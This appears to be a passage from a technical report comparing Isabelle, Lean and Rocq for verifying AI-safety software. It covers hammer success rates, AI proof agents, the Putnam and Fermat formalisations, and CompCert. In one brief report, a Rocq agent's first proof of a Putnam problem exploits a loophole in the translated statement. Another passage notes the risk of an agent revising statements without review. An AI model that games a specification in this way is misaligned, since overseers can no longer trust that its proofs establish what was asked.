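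These tools are good at catching wrong definitions by finding counterexamples. Suppose someone defines a permitted policy as one that chooses an allowed action in *some* state, when they meant *every* state. They then try to prove that a permitted policy never sends email without approval. A counterexample needs only two states, one where the policy chooses an allowed action and one where it sends email without approval. Those states would help the user see that "some" should be "every", whereas a failed proof might send them looking for a missing lemma.

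A theorem with contradictory hypotheses needs a different check, because it is true and has no counterexample. The user can claim that the hypotheses imply `False` and search for a counterexample, which would be an agent that satisfies all of them. No such agent exists for the quantilizer bound with the typing error `g a * q` and q fixed at 1/2, so the search would find nothing. This would suggest that the hypotheses are contradictory but wouldn't prove it, since the tools check only small cases. Nitpick also approximates real numbers, so a companion theorem with an explicit example is safer when probabilities are involved.

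Lean's Plausible and Rocq's QuickChick test statements on generated inputs, much as Isabelle's Quickcheck does. A safety project can use any of the three to test a statement before spending money on a proof.

### How often does Sledgehammer succeed?

Böhme and Nipkow tested three provers, E, SPASS and Vampire, on all 1,240 goals in seven Isabelle theories, with subjects from a cryptographic protocol to the fundamental theorem of algebra. Each prover had up to 120 seconds per goal. At least one found a proof for 54% of the goals, and Metis could rebuild a proof for 48%, which is the figure that matters to users. That rate varied from 18% for the Fourier transform to 63% for the fundamental theorem of algebra. Running all three provers for only five seconds each gave 44%, as much as the best single prover achieved in two minutes.

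Metis failed to rebuild about a tenth of the proofs that the provers found. It usually ran out of time, but some of the proofs were wrong. The default translation at the time left out some type information to save effort, which occasionally let a prover apply a lemma to the wrong kind of object. Isabelle rejected these proofs when Metis tried to rebuild them.

In the much larger 2022 study, Desharnais and colleagues took 5,000 goals from 50 randomly chosen AFP entries and gave each of 17 provers 30 seconds per problem. The best prover, cvc5, proved 2,859 goals (57%) in its best configuration. All the provers together, across every tested configuration, proved 70%. Sixteen well-chosen configurations, which a machine with 16 threads could run in 30 seconds, did almost as well. In the basic configuration, half of cvc5's successful proofs took 0.3 seconds or less.

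The 2022 study didn't take the last step of rebuilding the proofs in Isabelle, so its figures should be compared with the 2010 figure of 54%, not 48%. Even then, the two studies used different goals. The 2022 study also used the simplest lemma filter. An earlier test with learned filters had reached 76.7% on the 2010 goals, which Desharnais and colleagues suspect were fairly easy.

*Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), the latest evaluation found for this report, focuses on rebuilding outside provers' proofs in Isabelle. Its method gives Metis the values that the outside prover substituted for a lemma's variables. In the quantilizer example, Metis would be given c(a) as the number to multiply by and wouldn't have to search for it. The evaluation covered more than 3,300 cases in which E, Vampire or Zipperposition had found a proof, using Isabelle and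 AFP versions from October 2024. The method improves Sledgehammer's success rate about as much as an older technique that writes out the outside proof step by step in Isar.

As *QED at Large* (2020) points out for hammers in general, all these tests are limited because they re-prove finished developments, which already have good definitions and useful intermediate steps. A team with a new definition of an overseer has neither yet, so it should expect Sledgehammer to prove less at the start and more once the team has proved some basic lemmas.

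### Why dependent types make translation harder

Isabelle's logic is close to what the provers accept. If a prover supports higher-order logic with type variables, Sledgehammer can pass it a lemma about filtering lists unchanged. Standard provers have no equivalent of the dependent types in Lean and Rocq. A translator can drop the extra information in these types, but the resulting proofs may be rejected by Lean or Rocq. It can instead add formulas to represent that information, which gives the provers more to search through.

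Definitional equality also complicates translation, because a Lean proof can replace n+1 with the successor of n without citing a lemma. An outside prover treats these as two different expressions unless the translator supplies the equation.

Even empty types need special treatment. In the Rocq encoding of a decision process, a state in which nothing is permitted has an empty type of actions. The provers assume that every type has at least one element, so they could "prove" that some action is always permitted. Vampire-Hammer, a new hammer for Lean described in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026), lets the prover make this assumption at first, but if the proof uses it, the tool must prove the case of an empty type separately.

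Rocq's logic is constructive by default, but the automatic provers that hammers usually call are classical, so Rocq may be unable to rebuild a correct proof they find unless the team adds a classical axiom. Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues (*Hammering towards QED*, 2016) thought constructive systems like Rocq were hard to connect to first-order provers, but expected them to still benefit from lemma search.

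### CoqHammer and the Lean hammers

CoqHammer uses machine learning to select lemmas, translates the goal into first-order logic and runs external provers such as E, Vampire and Z3. It then uses its own tactics to search for a Rocq proof, using the lemmas from the external prover's proof. According to *Concrete Semantics with Coq and CoqHammer* (2018), the user replaces the `hammer` command with the tactic CoqHammer suggests. CoqHammer also includes `sauto`, a stronger version of Rocq's standard search tactics that needs no external prover.

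*Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* (2020) reports that CoqHammer's individual strategies proved between 17.5% and 28.8% of the Coq 8.5 standard library, and all of them together proved 40.8%. *QED at Large* gives 44.5%. The 2020 paper's own system, which learns tactics from earlier proofs, proved 39.4% of the 8,231 lemmas that two versions of the library had in common, while CoqHammer proved 42.9%. Together they proved 56.7%, so a Rocq team has a good reason to install both.

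CoqHammer struggles with proofs that need induction or many intermediate steps. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lemma that removing a node from a graph leaves the maximum degree unchanged under certain conditions. The human proof uses over 25 tactics and several definitions, and CoqHammer can't prove the lemma in a single call.

Lean had no complete general-purpose hammer until Zhu, Clune and colleagues released LeanHammer with *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025). It combines a small neural network that selects lemmas, Lean's search tactic Aesop, a translator, the external prover Zipperposition, and Duper, which rebuilds the proof in Lean. They tested it on 500 Mathlib theorems held out of the training data, allowing 10 seconds per call to Zipperposition and 300 seconds per theorem. The standard version proved 30.1%. Trying four versions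 of the pipeline raised this to 33.3%, and adding two smaller selection networks raised it to 37.3%. Given the lemmas from the human proofs, LeanHammer could prove 43.0%, so imperfect selection accounts for only part of the failures. Other unproved theorems involved dependent types that the translator couldn't handle, or needed induction or arithmetic.

LeanHammer did worse outside Mathlib, proving an average of 20.7% of the theorems from six other projects. It proved none from a project on Carleson's theorem in analysis and 38% from Foundation, the library with provability logic. Selecting lemmas did not raise the Foundation figure. By default, the lemma selector sends the current goal and the project's own lemmas to a central server. A team with confidential specifications can run its own server, since the code is public.

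Vampire-Hammer, from October 2026, is stronger at proof search itself. It proved 96,289 of 196,083 Mathlib theorems, or 49%, within 10 seconds each, including the kernel check. It proved 21,158 that none of the other Lean tools in the test could. But Bodingbauer and Kovács gave every tool the lemmas used in the original proof, which a user working on a new theorem doesn't have. The tools could also use Mathlib's registered simplification rules, and in some cases an earlier theorem was already much the same.

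### What grind and bv_decide do differently

Lean's `grind` tactic works inside Lean, without translating the goal or calling an outside program. It tracks which expressions are equal, applies lemmas when their patterns match something in the goal, splits the proof into cases, and has built-in solvers for areas such as linear arithmetic. According to *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026), `grind` works directly on Lean expressions, so it avoids most of the translation problems above. However, it uses only lemmas that somebody has marked for it or that the user names, rather than searching the whole library. For the quantilizer step, which multiplies two unknown quantities, a user would probably have to name the lemma about multiplying inequalities.

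This makes `grind` better suited to software verification than to finding an obscure theorem in analysis. He and colleagues collected 754 verification conditions, the small facts that together show a program is correct. `grind` proved 85.0% of them, while their own tool, crush, which calls an outside solver, produced checked proofs for 91.9%. For another 2.1%, the solver reported success but crush produced no checked proof. Accepting those results would add the solver and the translation to the trusted computing base. One of the four test suites was their own, so an independent test would be useful. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) also ranks `grind` behind its own tool, QuerySMT, but ahead of the older lean-smt, on problems about integers and natural numbers.

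`bv_decide` has a narrower purpose. It proves facts about true-or-false values and numbers with a fixed number of bits. Suppose an access-control service stores permissions as 64 bits and combines each request x with a mask m. The team wants to know that the result never contains a permission outside the mask:

```lean
-- uncompiled sketch
example (x m : BitVec 64) : (x &&& m) ||| m = m := by
  bv_decide
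```

`bv_decide` turns the claim into a formula about individual bits and gives it to a SAT solver. There are finitely many cases, so the solver will settle any such claim given enough time, and it finds a counterexample if the claim is false. The solver also produces a certificate, which Lean checks with a verified program. As first designed, the tactic ran that program as compiled code, so the proof relied on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting Lean's compiler. A project that allows only the three standard axioms, as L4YAML does, should check the axiom report before adopting the tactic.

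### Is anything comparable with Sledgehammer?

Paulson claims that "there is nothing comparable to sledgehammer". The results above fit on one table, but they don't form a ranking.

| Tool | Test | Finds its own lemmas | Rebuilds the proof | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer, 2010 | 1,240 Isabelle goals, 120 s per prover | Yes | Yes | 48% |
| Sledgehammer, 2022 | 5,000 AFP goals, 30 s per prover | Yes | No | 57% with the best prover, 70% with all |
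| CoqHammer | Coq 8.5 standard library | Yes | Yes | 41% |
| LeanHammer | 500 Mathlib theorems, 300 s | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Vampire-Hammer | 196,083 Mathlib theorems, 10 s | No | Yes | 49% |
| `grind` | 754 verification conditions | No | Yes | 85% |

The Isabelle tests used goals from inside proofs as well as whole theorems. Desharnais and colleagues note that a whole theorem is generally harder to prove than a single goal, which puts the Rocq and Lean hammers at a disadvantage. They also note that supplying only the lemmas a proof needs makes a problem easier, which helps Vampire-Hammer.

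Even a rival team, Zhu and colleagues, calls Sledgehammer the most successful hammer in use, and it was probably still the best complete hammer in October 2026. But Paulson's "nothing comparable" now looks too strong. LeanHammer keeps about three quarters of its proofs when it has to find the lemmas itself. If Vampire-Hammer kept the same share, it would still prove about 38% of Mathlib's theorems, in seconds. That estimate is rough and can't be tested until someone connects Vampire-Hammer to a lemma selector, which Bodingbauer and Kovács plan to do.

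### Do hammers still matter when AI systems write the proofs?

Hammers and language models tend to fail at different things. Zhang, Di and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for eight complete proofs of their graph lemma. All eight had the right overall plan, but Rocq rejected them. The model cited lemmas that didn't exist, left gaps, and in seven cases used a ≤ sign that had the wrong meaning in that file. Their system, Quarry, uses a model only to propose plans made of smaller lemmas, estimates which plan CoqHammer is most likely to complete, and runs CoqHammer on each lemma. It split the graph lemma into 12 parts and proved it. With ten minutes per theorem, Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems on three benchmarks, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the best competing system.

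Several Isabelle systems divide the work in a similar way. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) lets the model suggest lemmas for Sledgehammer to use or avoid. If the model invents a lemma, the system ignores the name, so a mistake that would break an ordinary proof does little harm. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls Sledgehammer's own performance on the paper's tasks "far from satisfactory". But when the system's model-guided search gets stuck, it passes the most promising unfinished goals to Sledgehammer, which can often prove them even though it couldn't prove the original goal.

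*IsabeLLM* (2026) also gives the model counterexamples and error messages. On 16 lemmas from a verification of a consensus protocol, success rates ranged from 67.5% to 94.4%, depending on the model. An earlier version had failed on one lemma unless a person ran a newer Sledgehammer by hand. With that Sledgehammer built in, the best model proved the lemma in 90% of attempts, usually after a single call to the model. The new version changed several other things, so the improvement may not be due to Sledgehammer alone.

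In July, Cezary Kaliszyk, a co-author of CoqHammer, described the largest of these experiments in *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (2026). He reports that he and three colleagues had AI systems formalize 39 sections of a topology textbook in Isabelle. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the outline, and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the placeholders with proofs, with occasional human steering. In 19 active days they produced 78,277 lines with 693 proved statements, including Tychonoff's theorem. More than 90% of the material wasn't in Isabelle's library.

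Kaliszyk lists faster reuse of standard facts among Isabelle's advantages over Megalodon, the simpler proof assistant in which Josef Urban had tried the same book. But he also found the automation unpredictable. A model might insert a call to `auto`, Isabelle's general-purpose tactic, that ran for minutes, and a model that persisted with the same approach could repeatedly start runaway searches. The team therefore had the model write the whole outline with `sorry` at every difficult step and build it only to check the structure. They then ran Sledgehammer on all the gaps at once, kept the fastest proofs, and split the remaining goals into smaller ones. Any project that lets a model run Isabelle should use the same workflow and put a strict time limit on every call.

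Lean users probably won't escape the problem by switching. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) found in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* that a change to `grind`'s choices that helps one proof can break another, so they had to apply their learned changes only after the ordinary tactic had failed.

It is hard to tell how much work Sledgehammer saved Kaliszyk's team. Urban's Megalodon run produced about 130,000 lines in two weeks, but lines in different systems aren't comparable, and each system had only one run. In a later experiment, none of the four competing agents used Megalodon's automation, so a project can't assume that a model will call a hammer just because one is available. A better test would give one model the same goals with and without Sledgehammer and compare successes and cost.

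A hammer is worth having for a team that pays for every model call, because it runs on an ordinary computer and often answers within seconds. It can also clean up finished proofs. Paulson uses Sledgehammer to replace long stretches of detail in messy AI-written proofs with short calls, which leaves less text to maintain. For a team with a large AI budget, Sledgehammer is a weaker reason to choose Isabelle than it was when people wrote every step, because a capable model can search the library and fill many of the same gaps.

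## How well do AI provers work in each system?

The best-known AI-written proofs are in Lean, but AI provers now also write long and difficult proofs in Rocq and Isabelle. Researchers have rarely run the same model with comparable tools on the same problems in two systems, so it is hard to tell how much of Lean's record is due to Lean itself. In the closest comparisons, the agent's tools and helper models seem to have mattered at least as much as the proof assistant.

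### How an agent works with a proof assistant

Many current AI provers are general coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, connected to a proof assistant. To prove the quantilizer bound, for example, an agent writes a complete attempt and has the proof assistant check the file. If the attempt cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the error message gives the line, and the agent searches the library for the right name. If a tactic fails because it needs the fact that c(a) isn't negative, the agent can see from the open goal what is missing and supply it. The agent repeats this until the file has no errors or placeholders.

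Open goals are useful feedback for an AI prover. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had 30 minutes to build and verify an interpreter, once with Rocq and once with Dafny, a language that leaves proofs to an automatic solver. It finished with Rocq but not with Dafny. When a Rocq tactic failed, the agent could see which subgoal remained. Lean and Isabelle also display open goals, so this result doesn't favour Rocq over either.

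Agents usually reach the proof assistant through an MCP server, which gives them a set of commands in a standard format (the Model Context Protocol). Lean's most popular server, lean-lsp-mcp, displays the goal at any point in a proof, tries several tactics at once and searches Mathlib. Rocq's counterpart, rocq-mcp, compiles files, searches libraries and tests up to 20 tactics in parallel. For Isabelle, *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) connects an agent through Isabelle/Q, which offers proof states, fact search and Sledgehammer. Some AI provers make fewer model calls by doing routine repairs without the model. For example, *IsabeLLM* removes lemma names that the model invented and tries Sledgehammer on a failed proof before calling the model again.

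Results also depend on how the agent is run. *AutoformBench* (2026) compares Claude Code with a simpler agent loop on the same Lean problems. Claude Code solved 20 that the simpler loop didn't. On 18 of these, both followed the same mathematical plan, but the simpler loop stopped with one or two gaps left in the proof. On Bézout's theorem, which counts the intersections of curves, the simpler loop added 442 lines and left the core unfinished, while Claude Code added 1,740 and completed the proof. Claude Code also cost less on all 20 problems, with a median of $56 compared with $120.

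### Why Lean might have a head start

Training data is the most obvious reason. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) point out that AlphaProof and the specialised provers that followed it, such as DeepSeek-Prover and Aristotle, all target Lean. They expect this to matter less for general models, whose mathematical reasoning depends little on the proof language.

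Specialised provers have also lost much of their lead. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports preliminary tests on two Lean benchmarks in which agents based on Claude Code did best. Aristotle came close, but models trained to write whole proofs in one go were well behind. The small number of specialised provers for Rocq and Isabelle is therefore less of a disadvantage than it once was.

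General models may still default to Lean. Researchers tested giving agents "Lean-ism hints" in a Rocq interface, and the name suggests that models slip into Lean when they write Rocq. For software proofs, the best training material may be in the older systems. *HybridProver* (2025) notes that AI provers have neglected Isabelle even though engineers use it more widely to verify systems. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) takes 4,257 test lemmas from the core of Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and only 72 from its unfinished Lean port.

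Faster checking lets an agent make more attempts in the same time, but speed depends heavily on the interface. One Rocq server reduced the time for a check from 266 milliseconds to about 1 millisecond by keeping a session open instead of recompiling the file. A comparison of the three systems would mean little unless their interfaces were equally efficient.

*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) comes closest to a fair test of Isabelle, Lean and Rocq, because it states the same 600 facts about industrial programs in each. The best neural prover proved only 2.08% of them on its first attempt, which is too few to rank the three systems usefully. Somebody should repeat the test with current agents.

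### The 2025 Putnam problems in Rocq and Lean

The Putnam is an annual 12-problem mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. Baudart and colleagues gave the 2025 problems to an agent with Rocq tools, and it solved 10. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solved all 12 in Lean with a slightly older Claude model. Neither agent had access to the web.

| | Rocq: Baudart and colleagues | Lean: Liu and colleagues |
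|---|---|---|
| Solved | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Other models | None reported | Gemini 3 Pro for informal proofs, GPT-5.2 for hints |
| Organisation | 141 subagents, partly in parallel | Strictly sequential |
| Time | 17.7 hours active, 51.6 in all | About 65 hours |
| Cost | About $1,760 (1.9 billion tokens) | Budgets adding up to about $1,800 |

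The total costs are close, but the teams divided the money differently. The Rocq agent failed on problems A5 and B6, which account for the difference in results. Liu and colleagues knew these two problems were much harder, so they budgeted about $1,300 for them and about $50 for each of the others. The Rocq agent used an estimated 800 million tokens on A5 and B6, or roughly $740 at its average price. Liu and colleagues' budget figures are approximate, but the Lean agent probably had considerably more to spend on these two problems.

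The Lean agent also had more help. It solved only four problems without Gemini's informal proofs, and all but A5 with them. On A5, it kept getting stuck on one lemma about permutations. Liu and colleagues then had a subagent work on that lemma alone, starting from a hint by GPT-5.2, and this led to a solution. The Rocq agent had to write its own hints. It used 91 subagents on B6, many of which worked on the same difficulty without a new idea.

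The problem statements weren't identical either. Liu and colleagues took formal statements from another Lean project, while Baudart and colleagues had theirs translated from other Lean versions. The Rocq agent's ten solutions include A3, but its first proof of A3 exploited a loophole in the translated statement. The agent proved a corrected version in a separate session, after the researchers pointed it to a better formulation.

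A difference of two problems would be weak evidence even if everything else had been equal. If neither system had an advantage and their results differed on two problems, both differences would favour Lean one time in four. Results vary much more than this between Lean agents. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Hilbert, an open-source Lean agent, solved four of the same 12 problems and Aristotle solved nine. LEAP's own system solved all 12 in 822 minutes, while Numina-Lean-Agent took 3,889, though the two used different models and settings. The Putnam results show that a general agent can do hard competition mathematics in Rocq, but they don't show that Lean is better for it.

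### Moving a tool interface from Rocq to Lean

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) measured how much tools matter by changing them while keeping the model fixed. The experiment started with a server that could only compile a Rocq file. Claude Fable 5 then proposed one feature at a time, and smaller Claude models tried to prove a fixed set of problems with and without it. In the main phase, a feature normally stayed if it produced at least two more successes than failures at some level of difficulty and didn't do much harm at the others.

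The final version can step through a proof, go back, and try a set of standard tactics automatically. It also gives hints when an attempt fails. Viennot and colleagues compared it with the compiler alone and with rocq-mcp on 244 competition problems in Rocq, allowing five minutes for each:

| Model | Compiler only | rocq-mcp | Evolved tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 33% | 48% |
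| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 80% | 88% |

Better tools raised every model's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. Standard tactics alone solved 21% of the problems, so simple automation accounts for part of the gain. The agents often used a search command, but it didn't raise their success rate on these exercises. It may help more in a project that depends on a large library.

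They then rebuilt the tools for Lean and tested them with Sonnet 5 on 60 Putnam problems from various years. With the rebuilt server, the model succeeded in 33% of attempts, no more than with Lean's compiler alone, while with lean-lsp-mcp it succeeded in 42%. On problems the model could solve with all three, the rebuilt server was cheapest, at $0.11 per solution against $0.14 for lean-lsp-mcp, and fastest, at 64 seconds against 86.

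One explanation is that the tools fix difficulties specific to Rocq. The Lean problems also left less room for improvement. With the compiler alone, Sonnet succeeded in 93% of attempts at the easy ones, and no server helped it solve a hard one. On the medium problems, its success rate was 5% with the compiler alone, 18% with the rebuilt server and 30% with lean-lsp-mcp. Sonnet's training may also have included Lean solutions to these problems, or even practice with lean-lsp-mcp. Mistral trained its Leanstral model with that server.

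A safety team should therefore test tools in the system it plans to use, on tasks like its own. On five small multi-file Rocq projects, the evolved tools raised Sonnet's success rate from 50% to 70% and Terra's from 40% to 50%. Terra did slightly worse with rocq-mcp than with the compiler alone.

### Isabelle on a laptop, and on seL4

*Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes Isabellm (a different program from IsabeLLM), which Hou built for Isabelle users who don't have expensive servers. Hou tested it on a 2021 MacBook Pro, and it works with a local or commercial model.

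For a short proof, Isabellm prompts the model for several possible next commands, usually three to eight, and runs each in Isabelle. It keeps the most promising results, mainly those with the fewest subgoals left, and repeats the process from there. For a longer proof, it first has the model write an Isar outline with `sorry` at each gap, then tries to fill the gaps one by one. If it can't fill a gap, it has the model rewrite the smallest block around the failure, then a larger block, and finally the whole proof.

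Isabellm proved some lemmas that Sledgehammer couldn't, but its repair stage was unreliable. Hou had language models write all of Isabellm's code, and even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro struggled to implement this stage as intended. The problem may therefore be in the code rather than in the design or in Isabelle.

The seL4 proofs are a harder test because they concern a real operating-system kernel and mostly use long sequences of tactics rather than readable Isar steps. Two papers from early 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, apply language models to them. As an example of what is difficult for existing models, the first paper compares failed model attempts at one seL4 theorem with the human proof. Its own system runs each proposed step in Isabelle and discards any state that repeats an earlier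 one or has a counterexample. It then continues from the state whose steps the model assigned the highest probability.

Neither this search system nor Isabellm shows what a current coding agent could do with seL4. The best evidence that such agents can work in Isabelle on a large scale is still Kaliszyk's topology experiment, but it covered textbook mathematics and was not also run in Lean or Rocq.

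### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

The largest AI-written proof in Lean is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the work began on 7 August 2026 and took about eleven days. Many Claude agents worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Anthropic says that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line theorem statement.

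Prove2Me divides the work into cards. Each card holds one formal statement and its proof, once an agent has found one. The cards form a graph that records which results depend on which. Agents wrote the statements, and other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. The checkers caught several false statements early, so the provers didn't spend time on them.

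The agents followed the known proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor:

1. Suppose there is a solution. It gives rise to an elliptic curve with very unusual properties, called the Frey curve.
2. A theorem of Mazur shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the curve, its mod p representation, can't be broken into smaller pieces.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function.
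4. A theorem of Ribet then implies that a modular form of a particular simple type, weight 2 and level 2, must exist. No such form exists, so there was no solution.

Agents proved more than 2,000 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Their estimates of the remaining work were poor, so a safety team shouldn't base a budget on an agent's forecast. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, but they finished it that evening. One agent had estimated a few days for a lemma whose proof, as stated, required Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months. The whole run ended a week later.

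The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Even the lower figure is more than five times the size of Mathlib in October 2025. The proof contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers have accepted it. Readers can therefore check the theorem without trusting Anthropic, but they have to rely on the company's account of how little people helped during the run.

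The run relied on a great deal of earlier human work. Mathematicians had published the proof and detailed expositions of it. Mathlib supplied the general theory, and a project at Imperial College London supplied the plan for the opening steps. The agents also adapted 106 files from that project and an earlier one on a special case of the theorem. A team working in Rocq or Isabelle would first have had to replace all this Lean code. Nobody has tried, so we don't know how much longer the work would have taken.

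The result is also less reusable than you might expect from its size. The agents proved the deep theorems only in the special cases they needed, and Anthropic says the code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

Unlike most alignment theorems, Fermat's Last Theorem has a statement that is easy to check, because it fits on one line of elementary arithmetic and needs no new definitions.

Liu and colleagues describe a smaller project that is closer to what a safety team would do. A mathematician, a Lean expert and their agent formalized results from the mathematician's recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. They wrote more than 8,000 lines in less than two weeks of intermittent work. When the agent found that an intermediate statement was false, it could revise the statement. This is useful if the paper's author is there to review the change, but risky otherwise.

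### Proofs about programs

Rocq has some of the strongest results for software. CertiCoq is a verified compiler that translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its steps names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that this step preserves a program's meaning, which took the agent about 96 hours. The proof is about 6,000 lines of Rocq according to the paper's introduction and about 7,800 according to its abstract.

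Human experts had spent several months proving a closely related step, and the agent used their proof as a template. People guided the agent and reviewed its work, but they wrote no Rocq and seldom had to explain the reasoning. The task still involved more than copying, because the two steps differ in important technical ways, and one of the researchers had earlier given up on proving the new step by hand. The agent also found that the part of the old method that handles programs that run forever fails for the new step, and it proved a counterexample. The finished theorem therefore covers only programs that terminate.

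This is encouraging for a team that wants to extend an existing verified system, but it is weaker evidence about starting a new one. Comparing months with days is also unfair to the humans, who had to invent the method.

Other agents have worked in Rocq on a much larger scale, so huge AI-written developments are not unique to Lean. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof has reached 1.6 million lines. Many Claude Code agents write it in parallel and share a record of failed approaches to avoid repeating them.

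Sosso and colleagues tested three agents on CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 small programming problems. (An earlier version of their paper was called *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*.) For each problem, the agent must turn an English description into a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification. It must then write a program and prove it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one problem. The three agents completed up to 59, but they had newer models, better tools and more time.

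Errors in the benchmark caused most of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. A common error was writing "the input is valid *and* the output is correct" instead of "*if* the input is valid, the output is correct". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid. On the 78 problems without such faults, GPT-5.4 wrote and verified 72 programs, Claude Opus 4.6 70, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, 53.

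Each agent also verified programs against between 24 and 34 of the faulty specifications, usually because the fault made the specification too weak, so a successful proof didn't reveal the error. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from work in Rocq, where agents prove that compiled programs never crash. They argue that the main difficulty has moved from proving things to deciding what to prove. If they are right, a safety project should choose its system partly by how easily its specialists can read and test specifications in it.

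### How large is Lean's advantage?

Lean has a large advantage for mathematics that builds on Mathlib or an existing Lean project, as the Fermat proof did. This advantage comes from the material already available in Lean, so it would shrink if agents could easily port that material to other systems. For self-contained problems, the Putnam results are consistent with a small advantage for Lean or none. For proofs about programs, Rocq's record with current agents looks at least as strong as Lean's. Isabelle is the hardest to compare because the published work mixes custom search systems with one large experiment using general agents.

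None of these studies can separate the effect of the proof assistant from those of the model, its helpers, the tools, the budget and the wording of the statements. A fair test would give one model the same budget and carefully matched statements in all three systems. It would test the model both with the best tools available for each system and with only the compiler, and repeat every run several times.

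A safety team can do a small version of this with ten lemmas from its own project and two candidate systems. Claude Code spent a median of $56 per problem on its 20 extra problems in *AutoformBench*, and at that rate the team's 20 runs would cost about $1,100. The team would also have to write and check the statements in both systems, which would show how easily its people can work in each.

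## Which system suits the verification of software that AI systems run on?

Rocq has the widest range of tools for verifying software, including a verified C compiler and the most mature framework for concurrent programs. Isabelle has the best record of verifying isolation layers, which keep programs on the same machine apart. Lean is newer to this work and does best with cryptography and access control. AI agents can now write much of the proof in any of the three, but they still need a formal definition of the programming language and a trustworthy way to translate programs into machine code, which people have spent years building.

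### What a program proof needs

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its own code on a shared server. An operating-system kernel controls which files and memory the agent's programs can reach. A hypervisor beneath the kernel divides the server into virtual machines, so the company can keep its encryption keys in a different virtual machine from the agent. A cryptographic library protects the keys, and an access-control service decides which documents the agent may read. A compiler has translated all this software into machine code.

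To verify such a program, a team needs a formal meaning for its language, a specification, a proof, and a path to machine code. Suppose the program checks that a block of memory lies inside the agent's region by adding the block's start to its length and comparing the sum with the region's limit. On a machine with 8-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 255, a start of 100 and a length of 200 add up to 44. If the limit is 150, the check passes even though the block runs to 300. A team that modelled the program with ordinary whole numbers could prove the check correct despite this bug. If the formal meaning of the language includes machine arithmetic, the proof fails at the addition.

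The specification also needs thought. A check that always fails would satisfy a plausible specification such as "the check passes only if the block fits". Even a correct check is no use if the compiler mistranslates it.

None of this proves anything about a neural network's behaviour. A verified kernel can prevent a model's programs from accessing the keys, but it cannot stop the model from giving a user bad advice through a permitted channel.

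### CompCert's theorem and its limits

CompCert compiles a large subset of C. Its theorem concerns observable behaviour, such as input and output. If CompCert compiles a C program that has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program does only what the C program could have done.

The word "could" matters because C sometimes permits several behaviours. For example, C doesn't specify whether `f()` or `g()` runs first in `f() + g()`. If `f` prints A and `g` prints B, AB and BA are both correct, and CompCert may produce code that prints either.

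The condition about undefined behaviour is a serious limit. A C program that writes past the end of an array has no defined meaning from then on, so the theorem does not cover what the program does next. A sandbox with that fault will still have it after CompCert compiles it. Users need a separate proof that their program avoids such errors.

The theorem also covers only part of the process of turning source text into machine code. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a port of the compiler to Lean, says that the verified part starts from a syntax tree of the C program and ends with a syntax tree of the assembly code. Users therefore have to trust the parsing before it and the printing, assembling and linking after it. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) also lists the tool that turns CompCert's Rocq code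 into OCaml, and OCaml itself, among the things users have to trust.

Some complicated parts do not have to be trusted. For example, the register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, is ordinary OCaml code, but a verified checker inspects every result. The Isabelle code for decision processes checked the results of a fast Rust program in much the same way.

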